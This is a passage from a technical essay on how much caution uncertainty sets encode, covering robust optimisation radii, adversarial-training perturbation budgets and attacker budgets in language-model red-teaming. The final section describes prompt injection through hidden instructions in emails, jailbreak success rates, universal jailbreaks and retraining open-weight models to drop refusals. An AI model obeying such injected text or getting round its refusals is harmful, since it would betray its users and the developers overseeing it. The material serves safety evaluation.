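for targets between 3 and 11. At a target of 3.5, A survives a radius of 0.016, or a share of 25% for condition 5, while B fails without any shift. The developer picks A. At a target of 4.5, A survives a share of up to 35%, but B meets the target at every share, so the developer picks B. The switch comes at a target of 4.

The choice of target expresses the risk attitude. A hospital can often base the target on something concrete, such as the loss when its doctors work without the model. But a more generous target makes the developer more cautious, because it lets them give up more mean performance for protection. How narrowly a model misses the target also makes no difference under the rule. At a target of 3.99, B misses by 0.01 and the developer must choose A, even if the share of condition 5 could well reach 50%.

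With 100 records, the procedures lead to B under these conditions:

| Procedure | What the developer sets | When the developer picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square coverage | Confidence level | Above 98.8% |
| Detection error | Lowest permitted error probability | Below about 12% |
| Chance of failure | Tolerated chance of a loss above 10 | Below 20% |
| Cross-validation | Score on held-out data | With CVaR at $\tau$ below 2/3, but not with the mean |
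| Frontier | Mean loss accepted for lower variance | If a variance reduction of 16 is worth more than a mean loss of 1 |
| Robust satisficing | Acceptable expected loss | At 4 or more |

If the developer collects more records and the share stays at 20%, the switching points for coverage and detection error move, and any fixed setting eventually leads to A. The other four switching points do not move.

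### Learning the radius from data

Several methods from 2026 papers use a model to choose the radius or reshape the set, so that a developer can be more cautious when forecasts are poor. In Guo's method, one model predicts the centre of a Wasserstein set and another predicts its radius. The developer then enlarges the radii until they would have been large enough in a required share of held-out problems, a step called conformal calibration. The developer still chooses this share, known as the required coverage. In tests on inventory and portfolio problems, calibration made coverage more reliable but did not consistently produce smaller sets or better decisions. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over problems like the held-out ones, so it can fail when conditions change.

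The human choice is harder to see in Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*. This system invests in 20 large American companies. One neural network forecasts their returns and another sets a new radius each day, and a larger radius spreads the money more evenly. The training objective for the radius includes a penalty that depends on the error $e$ in the forecast:

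$$0.9\,(e - \rho) \ \text{ if } e > \rho, \qquad 0.1\,(\rho - e) \ \text{ if } e \le \rho.$$

A radius one unit too small therefore incurs nine times the penalty of a radius one unit too large. The network learns how large the errors tend to be, but Guo set the nine-to-one ratio by aiming for a radius that covers 90% of errors. Guo also set the weights on the other parts of the objective, the lowest permitted radius, and the score for choosing among five candidate systems. That score combined average loss, tail loss, calibration and the size of the radius.

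| Method | Average radius | Annual return | Average loss on worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Fixed radius | 35.4 | 27.5% | 2.66% |
| Learned radius without the calibration penalty | 1.0 | −10.6% | 3.53% |
| Forecasts without a radius | None | −25.2% | 4.74% |

The learned radius was about a third smaller than the fixed one and gave a slightly lower return with almost the same tail loss. It covered only 75.5% of the errors, against a target of 90%, so the system was less cautious than its target implied. Guo attributes the shortfall to the parts of the procedure that reward performance and small radii. Without the calibration penalty, the radius collapsed and covered no errors. The results come from one group of shares over 515 trading days, so the small differences between the learned and fixed radii are weak evidence about which is better.

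In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) correct the set's centre and shape before setting its radius. Suppose a forecasting model persistently puts the share of condition 5 at 12% when it is 20%. A set centred on 12% must extend at least eight percentage points to contain the true share, however much data the developer has, and a symmetric set must extend just as far in the wrong direction.

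Zhou and colleagues use held-out data to find such errors. If power outages exceed the forecast's 90th percentile 25% of the time instead of 10%, the forecasts give severe outages too little probability. The method then moves the outcomes to correct this, applying the same correction to every distribution in the set. They prove that the required radius can shrink towards zero as the correction becomes more accurate. In simulations and in planning for power outages, the method led to better decisions than sets around the original forecasts or forecasts from a retrained model. The developer still chooses how often the set may miss the true distribution.

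### Signs of a set that is too large or too small

A developer can check a radius from any of these procedures. Several signs suggest that the set is too large:

- As the radius grows, the mean loss keeps rising but the variance or tail loss has almost stopped falling.
- The worst distribution is hard to defend. For example, condition 5 makes up 45% of cases in it, although its share has never exceeded 24% in ten years of records and nobody can name a change that would raise it so far.
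- The model hardly responds to its input, for instance by giving every patient nearly the same probability of disease.
- The robust model does worse than the ordinary one on every past shift that the developer can reproduce.

Others suggest that it is too small:

- The average loss over a large batch of new cases exceeds the worst-case figure from training.
- A shift that has already happened is outside the set, such as a year in which condition 5 rose to 33% when the limit is 28%.
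- An automatic procedure has pushed the radius to zero or to its lowest permitted value.
- The robust and ordinary models make the same decisions, although the ordinary model has rare, severe failures that the developer wanted to prevent.

A radius can still be reasonable if one more record reverses the choice, as between 61 and 62 observations. A's worst expected loss is then within 0.004 of B's, so either model gives almost the same worst-case performance. The developer can decide on other grounds, such as A's lower average loss or how easily doctors can catch A's errors in condition 5.

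## Perturbation budgets in adversarial training

In adversarial training, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the uncertainty set. Developers could derive it from what they know about attackers or from the loss they can accept, but many reuse the value from earlier papers. They then also accept a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and protection that nobody worked out for their problem.

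### The training loop

The method of Mądry and colleagues alternates between attacking a network and updating it. For CIFAR10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, they set $\varepsilon = 8$ and repeated these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and change every pixel value at random by at most 8.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
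3. Pull back any pixel value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made seven moves.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

In symbols, each move of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back into the permitted set. The attack approximates the inner maximum of the min-max problem, and step 5 works on the outer minimum.

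Step 5 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst changes would differ for the updated network. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because it implies that a small step that lowers the loss at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds the worst image only approximately, but the loss under attack fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

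The objective encodes complete pessimism about changes inside the set. It scores every image as if an adversary had made the most damaging permitted change, even if every other permitted change is harmless. It gives no weight to changes outside the set, such as a change of 9 to one pixel value. A Wasserstein ball would let the adversary use more of a shared budget on some images than on others, but here every image has the same limit.

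Pessimistic training of this kind can produce a network that ignores its input, because no attack can change a constant answer. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although networks of that size could classify accurately after ordinary training.

### Where 8/255 came from

The customary budget goes back to rough judgements about what people notice. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked photographs from ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They used at most 16 in their later experiments because people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all. A year later, Mądry and colleagues used 8 for CIFAR10. They wanted the uncertainty set to capture visual similarity, but did not explain why they chose 8. For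 MNIST's handwritten digits, they used 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then made these numbers a standard with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under a fixed collection of attacks. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from the literature, on the understanding that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. Anyone comparing a new model with those on the leaderboard has to use the same budget.

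Changes of this size are sometimes visible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average distortions of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The paper avoids calling any of these changes imperceptible. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the average at 8/255 was 0.067, and a minority of the changes were visible on close inspection. Cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it scored about the same, 0.074. Such a crop can change pixel values along a sharp edge by far more than 8, so the customary set excludes a change that is about as noticeable as many it includes.

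The practice is no better founded outside image recognition. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that, as far as they know, researchers had chosen perturbation sizes for decision trees arbitrarily for each dataset. They propose a rule instead. The developer trains an ordinary random forest, which combines many decision trees, and searches for the $\varepsilon$ at which

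$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}} = 0.1.$$

For example, if the forest is normally right in 90% of cases, the rule selects the budget that reduces this to 81%. Gerlach and colleagues keep the target low because larger changes are likely to set off attack detectors. They use the resulting budget to test models and tune the training budget separately.

The rule is easy to repeat and adapts to each dataset, but the 10% is still a choice. The rule also bases the budget on how weak the ordinary model is instead of on what an attacker can do. On the larger or more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees tended to give smaller budgets. A developer whose ordinary model is more fragile would therefore test its replacement against weaker attacks.

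### How common attacks must be

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how many inputs attackers alter. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of clean inputs and 0% of attacked ones, and a robust model on 85% and 60%. If attackers alter a share $p$ of inputs, the two models are equally accurate overall when

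$$0.95(1-p) = 0.85(1-p) + 0.60p.$$

This gives $p = 1/7$, or about 14%. The problem has the same form as the choice between models A and B, with attacked inputs in place of condition 5.

A developer who wants the highest overall accuracy should therefore choose the robust model only if they believe that attackers will alter more than 14% of inputs. If they expect 5% and still choose it, they need another reason. One possibility is that errors under attack do more harm. At a bank that identifies customers by their faces, an ordinary error might make a customer try again, while a successful attack lets a thief into an account. If an error on an attacked input is $c$ times as costly as one on a clean input, the models tie at

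$$p = \frac{1}{1+6c}.$$

The threshold falls to 1.6% when attacked errors cost 10 times as much, and to 0.17% when they cost 100 times as much.

Ambiguity aversion is another possible reason. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 5%, but the share could be anything up to 20%. At 5%, the ordinary model is right on 90% of inputs and the robust one on 84%. At 20%, the ordinary model is right on 76% and the robust one on 80%, so someone who follows the maxmin rule picks the robust model. The developer does not have to specify which of these reasons applies, because the adversarial training objective sets $p$ to 100%.

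For real models, the share of images that attackers must alter before robust training gives higher overall accuracy has fallen. Mądry and colleagues' network was right on 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked ones, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. If the ordinary network is always wrong under attack, the two are equally accurate when attackers alter about 15% of images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255 was 75.28%, from a model with 93.6% clean accuracy. None of the CIFAR10 models is newer than 2024. The best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy, which puts the threshold at about 7% under the same assumption.

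But that robust model makes 6.4 errors per hundred clean images, and the best ordinary model makes 0.5. Bunzel points out that papers on robust training rarely report what an ordinary model would achieve, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy is lost. On average, robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

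These calculations treat the share of attacks as fixed. Attackers may try more often if they usually succeed, which strengthens the case for the robust model, but they may also ignore the budget, which weakens it.

### When the budget is too large

A perturbation budget is too large if it permits changes that alter what an image shows. Training and testing both use the original label, so a network that correctly recognises the new content is marked wrong. Enlarging the uncertainty set beyond this point no longer expresses more caution, because the loss is computed with the wrong label for some of the images in it.

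In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson et al. (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR10. They then fitted formulas for how accuracy under attack improves with network size and the amount and quality of data. The formulas predict that, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, this accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips of the time.

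To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the failures of their best model, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They showed the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that had fooled it to three people and to the language model GPT-4. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

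Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because fewer than two of the four participants gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network. In one example, an altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. More than a quarter of the model's apparent failures were on invalid images, and excluding those images raises its robust accuracy to 79.49%.

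The match between the two figures of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three people were members of the research team and they misread some of the unaltered images too. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people. Still, the invalid images show that a budget meant to preserve every label does not preserve all of them.

Training with too large a budget can make a network ignore real differences between images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. They altered handwritten digits, within a budget, so that people would read a different digit. They made some changes by hand and others with an algorithm that borrowed features from similar images of other digits, then asked 40 people to label the results. At a budget of 0.4 on the scale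 from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that it would keep the original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. The guarantee held, but the network's answers matched people's labels on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. Among networks trained with budgets between 0 and 0.4, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

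Digits are an unusually simple case, but *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports a related problem on CIFAR10. At a budget of 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, while the training label is still "frog". The paper compares budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 for several training methods, including the standard loop and TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of the network's predictions.

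| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| Standard loop | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

With the standard loop, the larger budget gave more protection at 16/255 but reduced clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. With TRADES, the larger budget made the network worse on every measure, including accuracy at that budget. To fix this, Addepalli and colleagues trained the network to keep its answer when an altered image still looks similar to the original, and to move part of the way towards a new answer when the attack makes the image resemble something else. This improved accuracy at both budgets.

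### When the budget is too small

Adversarially trained networks often lose their protection soon after an attack exceeds the training budget. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, trained at 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit and had very little robustness left at 0.4. Addepalli and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with TRADES at 8/255, and its accuracy under attack fell from 49% to 19% when they doubled the attacker's budget.

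Some of that fall does not matter, because some images altered by up to 16/255 no longer show the original object. To measure the failures that do matter, Addepalli and colleagues also used a gradient-free attack that tries random changes and tends to leave the object recognisable. The network's accuracy at 16/255 was 28% under this attack, so it still failed on many images that people would have classified correctly.

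A set can also be too small in only some directions. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) reports testing leading RobustBench models against an attack that limits the strength of each frequency component of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. At a limit of 20/255, where the perturbations still looked small, all the models had almost zero accuracy. This attack differed from the training attack in both shape and size, so the result does not show how much each difference contributed to the loss of accuracy.

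No single budget can avoid both errors. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while a random change of the same size doesn't alter what the image shows. A network should respond to the first change and ignore the second, but a limit on pixel changes treats them alike. A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. Under a perfect measure, images of the same thing would always be closer together than images of different things, so a developer could classify any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

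A developer can alter a few hundred images at several budgets and ask people outside the project to label them. The proposed budget is too large if people often give labels that differ from the originals at that budget, and too small if they keep the original labels well beyond it while the network misclassifies the images there. If a budget fails both tests, as may happen, the developer needs an uncertainty set of a different shape.

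### Between the average and the worst change

Some training objectives keep the budget but are less pessimistic inside it. They treat the change $\delta$ as random, usually with every permitted change equally likely, and give the damaging changes extra weight. Rice and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that scores each image by

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)^q\big]\right)^{1/q}.$$

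At $q = 1$ this score is the average loss over random changes, and as $q$ grows it approaches the worst loss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that the score is hard to compute during training and that a value such as $q = 10$ has no clear meaning for the person choosing it.

An alternative scores each image by a high quantile of its loss under random changes. A developer who tolerates failure on a fraction $\tau$ of changes uses the $1-\tau$ quantile, which the loss does not exceed on the other changes. At $\tau = 0.01$, the network must do well under 99% of random changes to an image, and the score ignores the other 1%. Quantiles are difficult to optimise, so training uses the CVaR at level $\tau$, which is never lower than the quantile. The algorithm estimates the CVaR for each image from a sample of random changes.

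With the CVaR at $\tau = 0.01$, the adversary can make any change up to 100 times as likely as before, but cannot settle on a single change. A real attacker can, and the results on CIFAR10 show how much this matters:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Right under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
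| Rice and colleagues' objective | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| CVaR over random changes | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Training with CVaR gave the best protection against random changes and reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but it left the network almost defenceless against an attacker. Robey and colleagues chose $\tau$ by cross-validation for this result. In a separate test, lower values of $\tau$ improved accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy. The figures for Rice and colleagues' objective come from Robey and colleagues' own comparison, so they may understate what Rice and colleagues could achieve with it.

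A simplified case explains the gap. Robey and colleagues consider a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed inputs, and limit the length of each perturbation. They prove that the loss in accuracy from this kind of robustness vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, for any fixed $\tau$ above zero. The loss does not vanish for full robustness, where $\tau = 0$.

Only the part of a change that lies along one particular direction can fool such a classifier, and a random change in many dimensions usually has only a small part in any one direction. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, 99% of random changes push the input less than about 4% as far in the harmful direction as an attacker could with a change of the same size. Training a classifier to withstand 99% of random changes therefore leaves out nearly everything an attacker would do.

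These objectives suit a developer who worries about accidents, such as noise from a cheap camera, and is willing to say how likely each change is. They encode an attitude to risk, and $\tau$ sets the level of caution. Robey later proposed using a quantile of the loss across domains, which applies the same idea to places such as hospitals instead of changes to pixels.

By the same break-even calculation, using the figures in the table, adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy than CVaR training only if attackers alter more than about 17% of images. CVaR training is slightly less accurate than ordinary training on both clean and attacked images, but more accurate on randomly altered ones, where it averages 93.77% compared with 91.31%. If nobody attacks, it has higher overall accuracy than ordinary training only when noise affects more than about 19% of images. A developer who expects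 less noise than that needs another reason to choose CVaR training, such as wanting fewer images on which the network often fails.

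## Attacker budgets in red-teaming and worst-case evaluations

Someone attacking a language model can usually type anything, so a limit like the one on pixel changes makes little sense. Evaluators limit the attacker's resources instead. In a red-team exercise with human or automated attackers, the uncertainty set contains every attacker whose resources stay within the *attacker budget*. A pass means only that the testers found no serious failure within that budget.

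### Five limits on the attacker

The budget has five dimensions:

- *Attempts*: how many times the attacker may try.
- *Time*: how long they can spend studying the model and planning.
- *Skill*: how much they know about the harmful task and about manipulating models.
- *Access*: whether they can only send messages, can also see which requests the safeguards block, or have the model's weights and can retrain it.
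- *Computing power*: how much automated searching or retraining they can afford.

Attackers can partly replace one resource with another. Someone with little skill, for example, may be able to run a program that makes thousands of attempts. But in an evaluation, a generous limit on one resource doesn't always make up for a tight limit on another. Testers who make a million attempts through a public website learn little about what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

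Some results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 show that a change in the attacker's skill alone can reverse a comparison between models. They concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan ran two automated attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks.

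| Model | Attempts that succeeded, standard attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the standard attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. These figures describe whole systems rather than single models. Fable 5.1's safeguards pass some requests to an older model, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in these tests came through that older model. The figures also come from tests without an extra filter for hidden instructions. With the filter on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 18.2% on Opus 5.

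### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, an attacker who makes $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.1% and that 1,000 people attack a model, most of them briefly:

| Attempts by each attacker | Chance that the attacker succeeds | Number of attackers | Expected number who succeed |
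|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 900 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10 | 6.3 |

About 24 of the 1,000 attackers succeed, and the ten most persistent account for about a quarter of those successes.

The developer could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0.1%, 1%, 9.5% or 63%, depending on the attack budget. If the rule is to release the model when the rate is below 5%, the model passes with a budget of up to 51 attempts and fails with 52 or more.

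A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. A red team that makes 100 attempts on this model has a 90% chance of finding nothing. After $n$ independent attempts without a success, the testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about $3/n$. If the true rate is at that limit, another attacker who makes $n$ attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

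Real attempts are often correlated, which can make these figures too high or too low. Suppose 1% of attackers in each row know a method that works 10% of the time, and the rest know nothing useful. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1%, but only about 7 attackers succeed, because those who don't know the method fail however often they try. If attackers learn from their failures, more of them succeed than the formula predicts. And if the first to succeed publishes the method, all 1,000 may succeed, since at least one of the 28,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

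In published results, successful attacks tend to cluster. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% after 25 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. Because of this clustering, the per-attempt rate alone cannot predict what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

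### Budgets in published tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card both appeared in September 2026. They state budgets in several different units:

| Test | Stated budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs on Claude Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from the model alone |
| 10a Labs on Claude Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
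| Anthropic's automated attacker on Claude Fable 5.1 | 400 calls, with feedback when safeguards block a request | About as robust as Claude Fable 5 |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark on Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 attempts per scenario | 1.0% attack success |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark on GPT-6 Astra | 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% attack success |

These figures don't fully specify the budget. For example, 74 hours could mean one expert working for two weeks or 37 people working two hours each. The two benchmark results come from nearly the same collection of attacks, but the companies may not have tested with equivalent safeguards.

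What counts as a failure can also depend on the boundaries of the set. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied critical steps. Anthropic reports these sessions separately and expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. A reader who thinks real attackers will combine models may want to count these sessions as failures.

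In one set of tests, OpenAI reports a separate success rate for each number of attempts an attacker might make. One unsafe answer in any of those attempts counts as a failure at that budget. Such a curve is more useful than a single percentage because readers can look up the rate at the budget they consider realistic.

Testers can also report the budget at which a model fails. When the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said that the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. The older model would therefore fail a test with a one-hour budget and the newer one would pass, but both would fail if the budget were several days.

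Evaluators sometimes choose a budget that they think exceeds what real attackers have. Anthropic describes the 200-attempt tests as "a deliberately permissive threat model" because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. Choosing such a budget is cautious about the number of attempts and the attacker's knowledge of the target, but the tests may still miss attackers who use other methods.

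### Retraining a model before its release

Anyone can download and retrain an *open-weight* model, so testing only the released version leaves out an important group of attackers, those who retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to include these attackers before OpenAI released gpt-oss by retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

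They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They excluded attackers who could train a similar model from scratch, to whom the release would probably matter less.

Access made a large difference on a test of long answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of their own biology tests, but lower on the others and on every hacking test.

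They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The results give only a lower bound on what the worst attacker in the set could do, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training datasets. They acknowledge that others might extract more from the model. The findings also apply only to that generation of models. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, two levels above its rating for o3, so the same attacker budget can now achieve much more.

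The case for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on its *marginal risk*, the danger it would add beyond that posed by models already available. Like regret, this measure depends on the alternatives. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. They found that gpt-oss added little risk, but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. If ten releases each raise attackers' chance of success by two percentage points, each stays within a marginal limit of three points, but together they raise it by 20 points.

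### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A popular model can receive billions of queries, far more than any red team can send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate what would happen in a larger deployment. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even if the first response is harmless.

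Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = K n^{-c},$$

where $K$ and $c$ are positive constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a big sample behave.

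For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $e^{-16}$, which is about one in nine million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. The exponent halves each time the number of queries $n$ grows tenfold, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries might have seen no failures.

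The method gives three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, which corresponds to a strict worst case.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

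Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their tests of worst-query risk for specific harmful answers, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones, was too low 72% of the time. That difference matters to a cautious developer because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

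The forecasts extrapolate to more attempts while holding the attacker's skill and access fixed. They assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. The experiments covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries depends on the same pattern continuing far beyond that range.

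### Three rules for a verdict

Testers with the same results can still reach different verdicts. In the choice between models A and B, suppose the five conditions are equally common types of attacker and each loss is the harm that type causes. The fifth type is the most skilled, and harm above 10 counts as a serious failure.

| Rule | Verdict | What sets the caution |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | A fails if the red team includes the fifth type, and B passes | The budget and the definition of a serious failure |
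| Failure rate at a stated budget | A passes if the developer tolerates a rate of 20% or more, and B always passes | The budget and the tolerated rate |
| Expected harm over attackers | A is better if the fifth type makes up less than 30% of attackers | The assumed mix of attackers and the scale of harm |

The any-failure rule is extremely cautious about attacks within the budget but ignores those outside it. If no one on the red team has the fifth type's skill, A causes harm of 1 in every test, compared with 4 for B, and so looks better. With a large enough budget, nearly every model fails, so the rule no longer distinguishes between them.

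A failure rate does distinguish between them, but it usually counts a minor failure the same as a disaster. It can also sound more reassuring than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten such requests would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. OpenAI has other safeguards to catch some of these attempts.

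Expected harm depends on both likelihood and severity. Suppose that success by an attacker who makes 10 attempts causes 1 unit of harm, success by one who makes 100 causes 10, and success by one who makes 1,000 causes 100, because persistent attackers tend to have more ambitious plans. The total expected harm from the 1,000 attackers is then about 727 units, and the ten most persistent account for 87% of it.

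Now suppose a new filter halves the success rate per attempt, to 0.05%. Expected harm falls by 285, to about 442. If the filter also blocks 1,000 harmless requests, it is worthwhile as long as blocking each one loses less than 0.285 in benefit. Under the any-failure rule applied to all 28,000 attempts, the filter makes almost no difference, because at least one attack is nearly certain to succeed with or without it.

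This rule is neutral about risk once the developer has chosen the scale of harm. It also requires an estimate of the mix of attackers, which nobody knows well. A developer can take the worst case over several plausible mixes, which brings back an uncertainty set but keeps the likelihoods within each mix.

A severity scale is a simpler way to avoid treating every failure alike. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, ranging from "informational" to "critical". It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily an attacker can find and use it. A jailbreak can become less severe over time. One that revealed a major software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, would rate much higher than one that reveals the same flaw today. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never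 lower it, which builds some caution into the scale.

### Likelihood, benefit and irreversible harm

Worst-case testing is best justified when attackers can choose where to attack. A failure that affects one random query in a million may be harmless if people encounter it by accident, but an attacker who finds it can repeat it on purpose. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept caution against such an attacker. Automation makes this worse because an attacker can send the same malicious email to thousands of people whose AI agents will read it.

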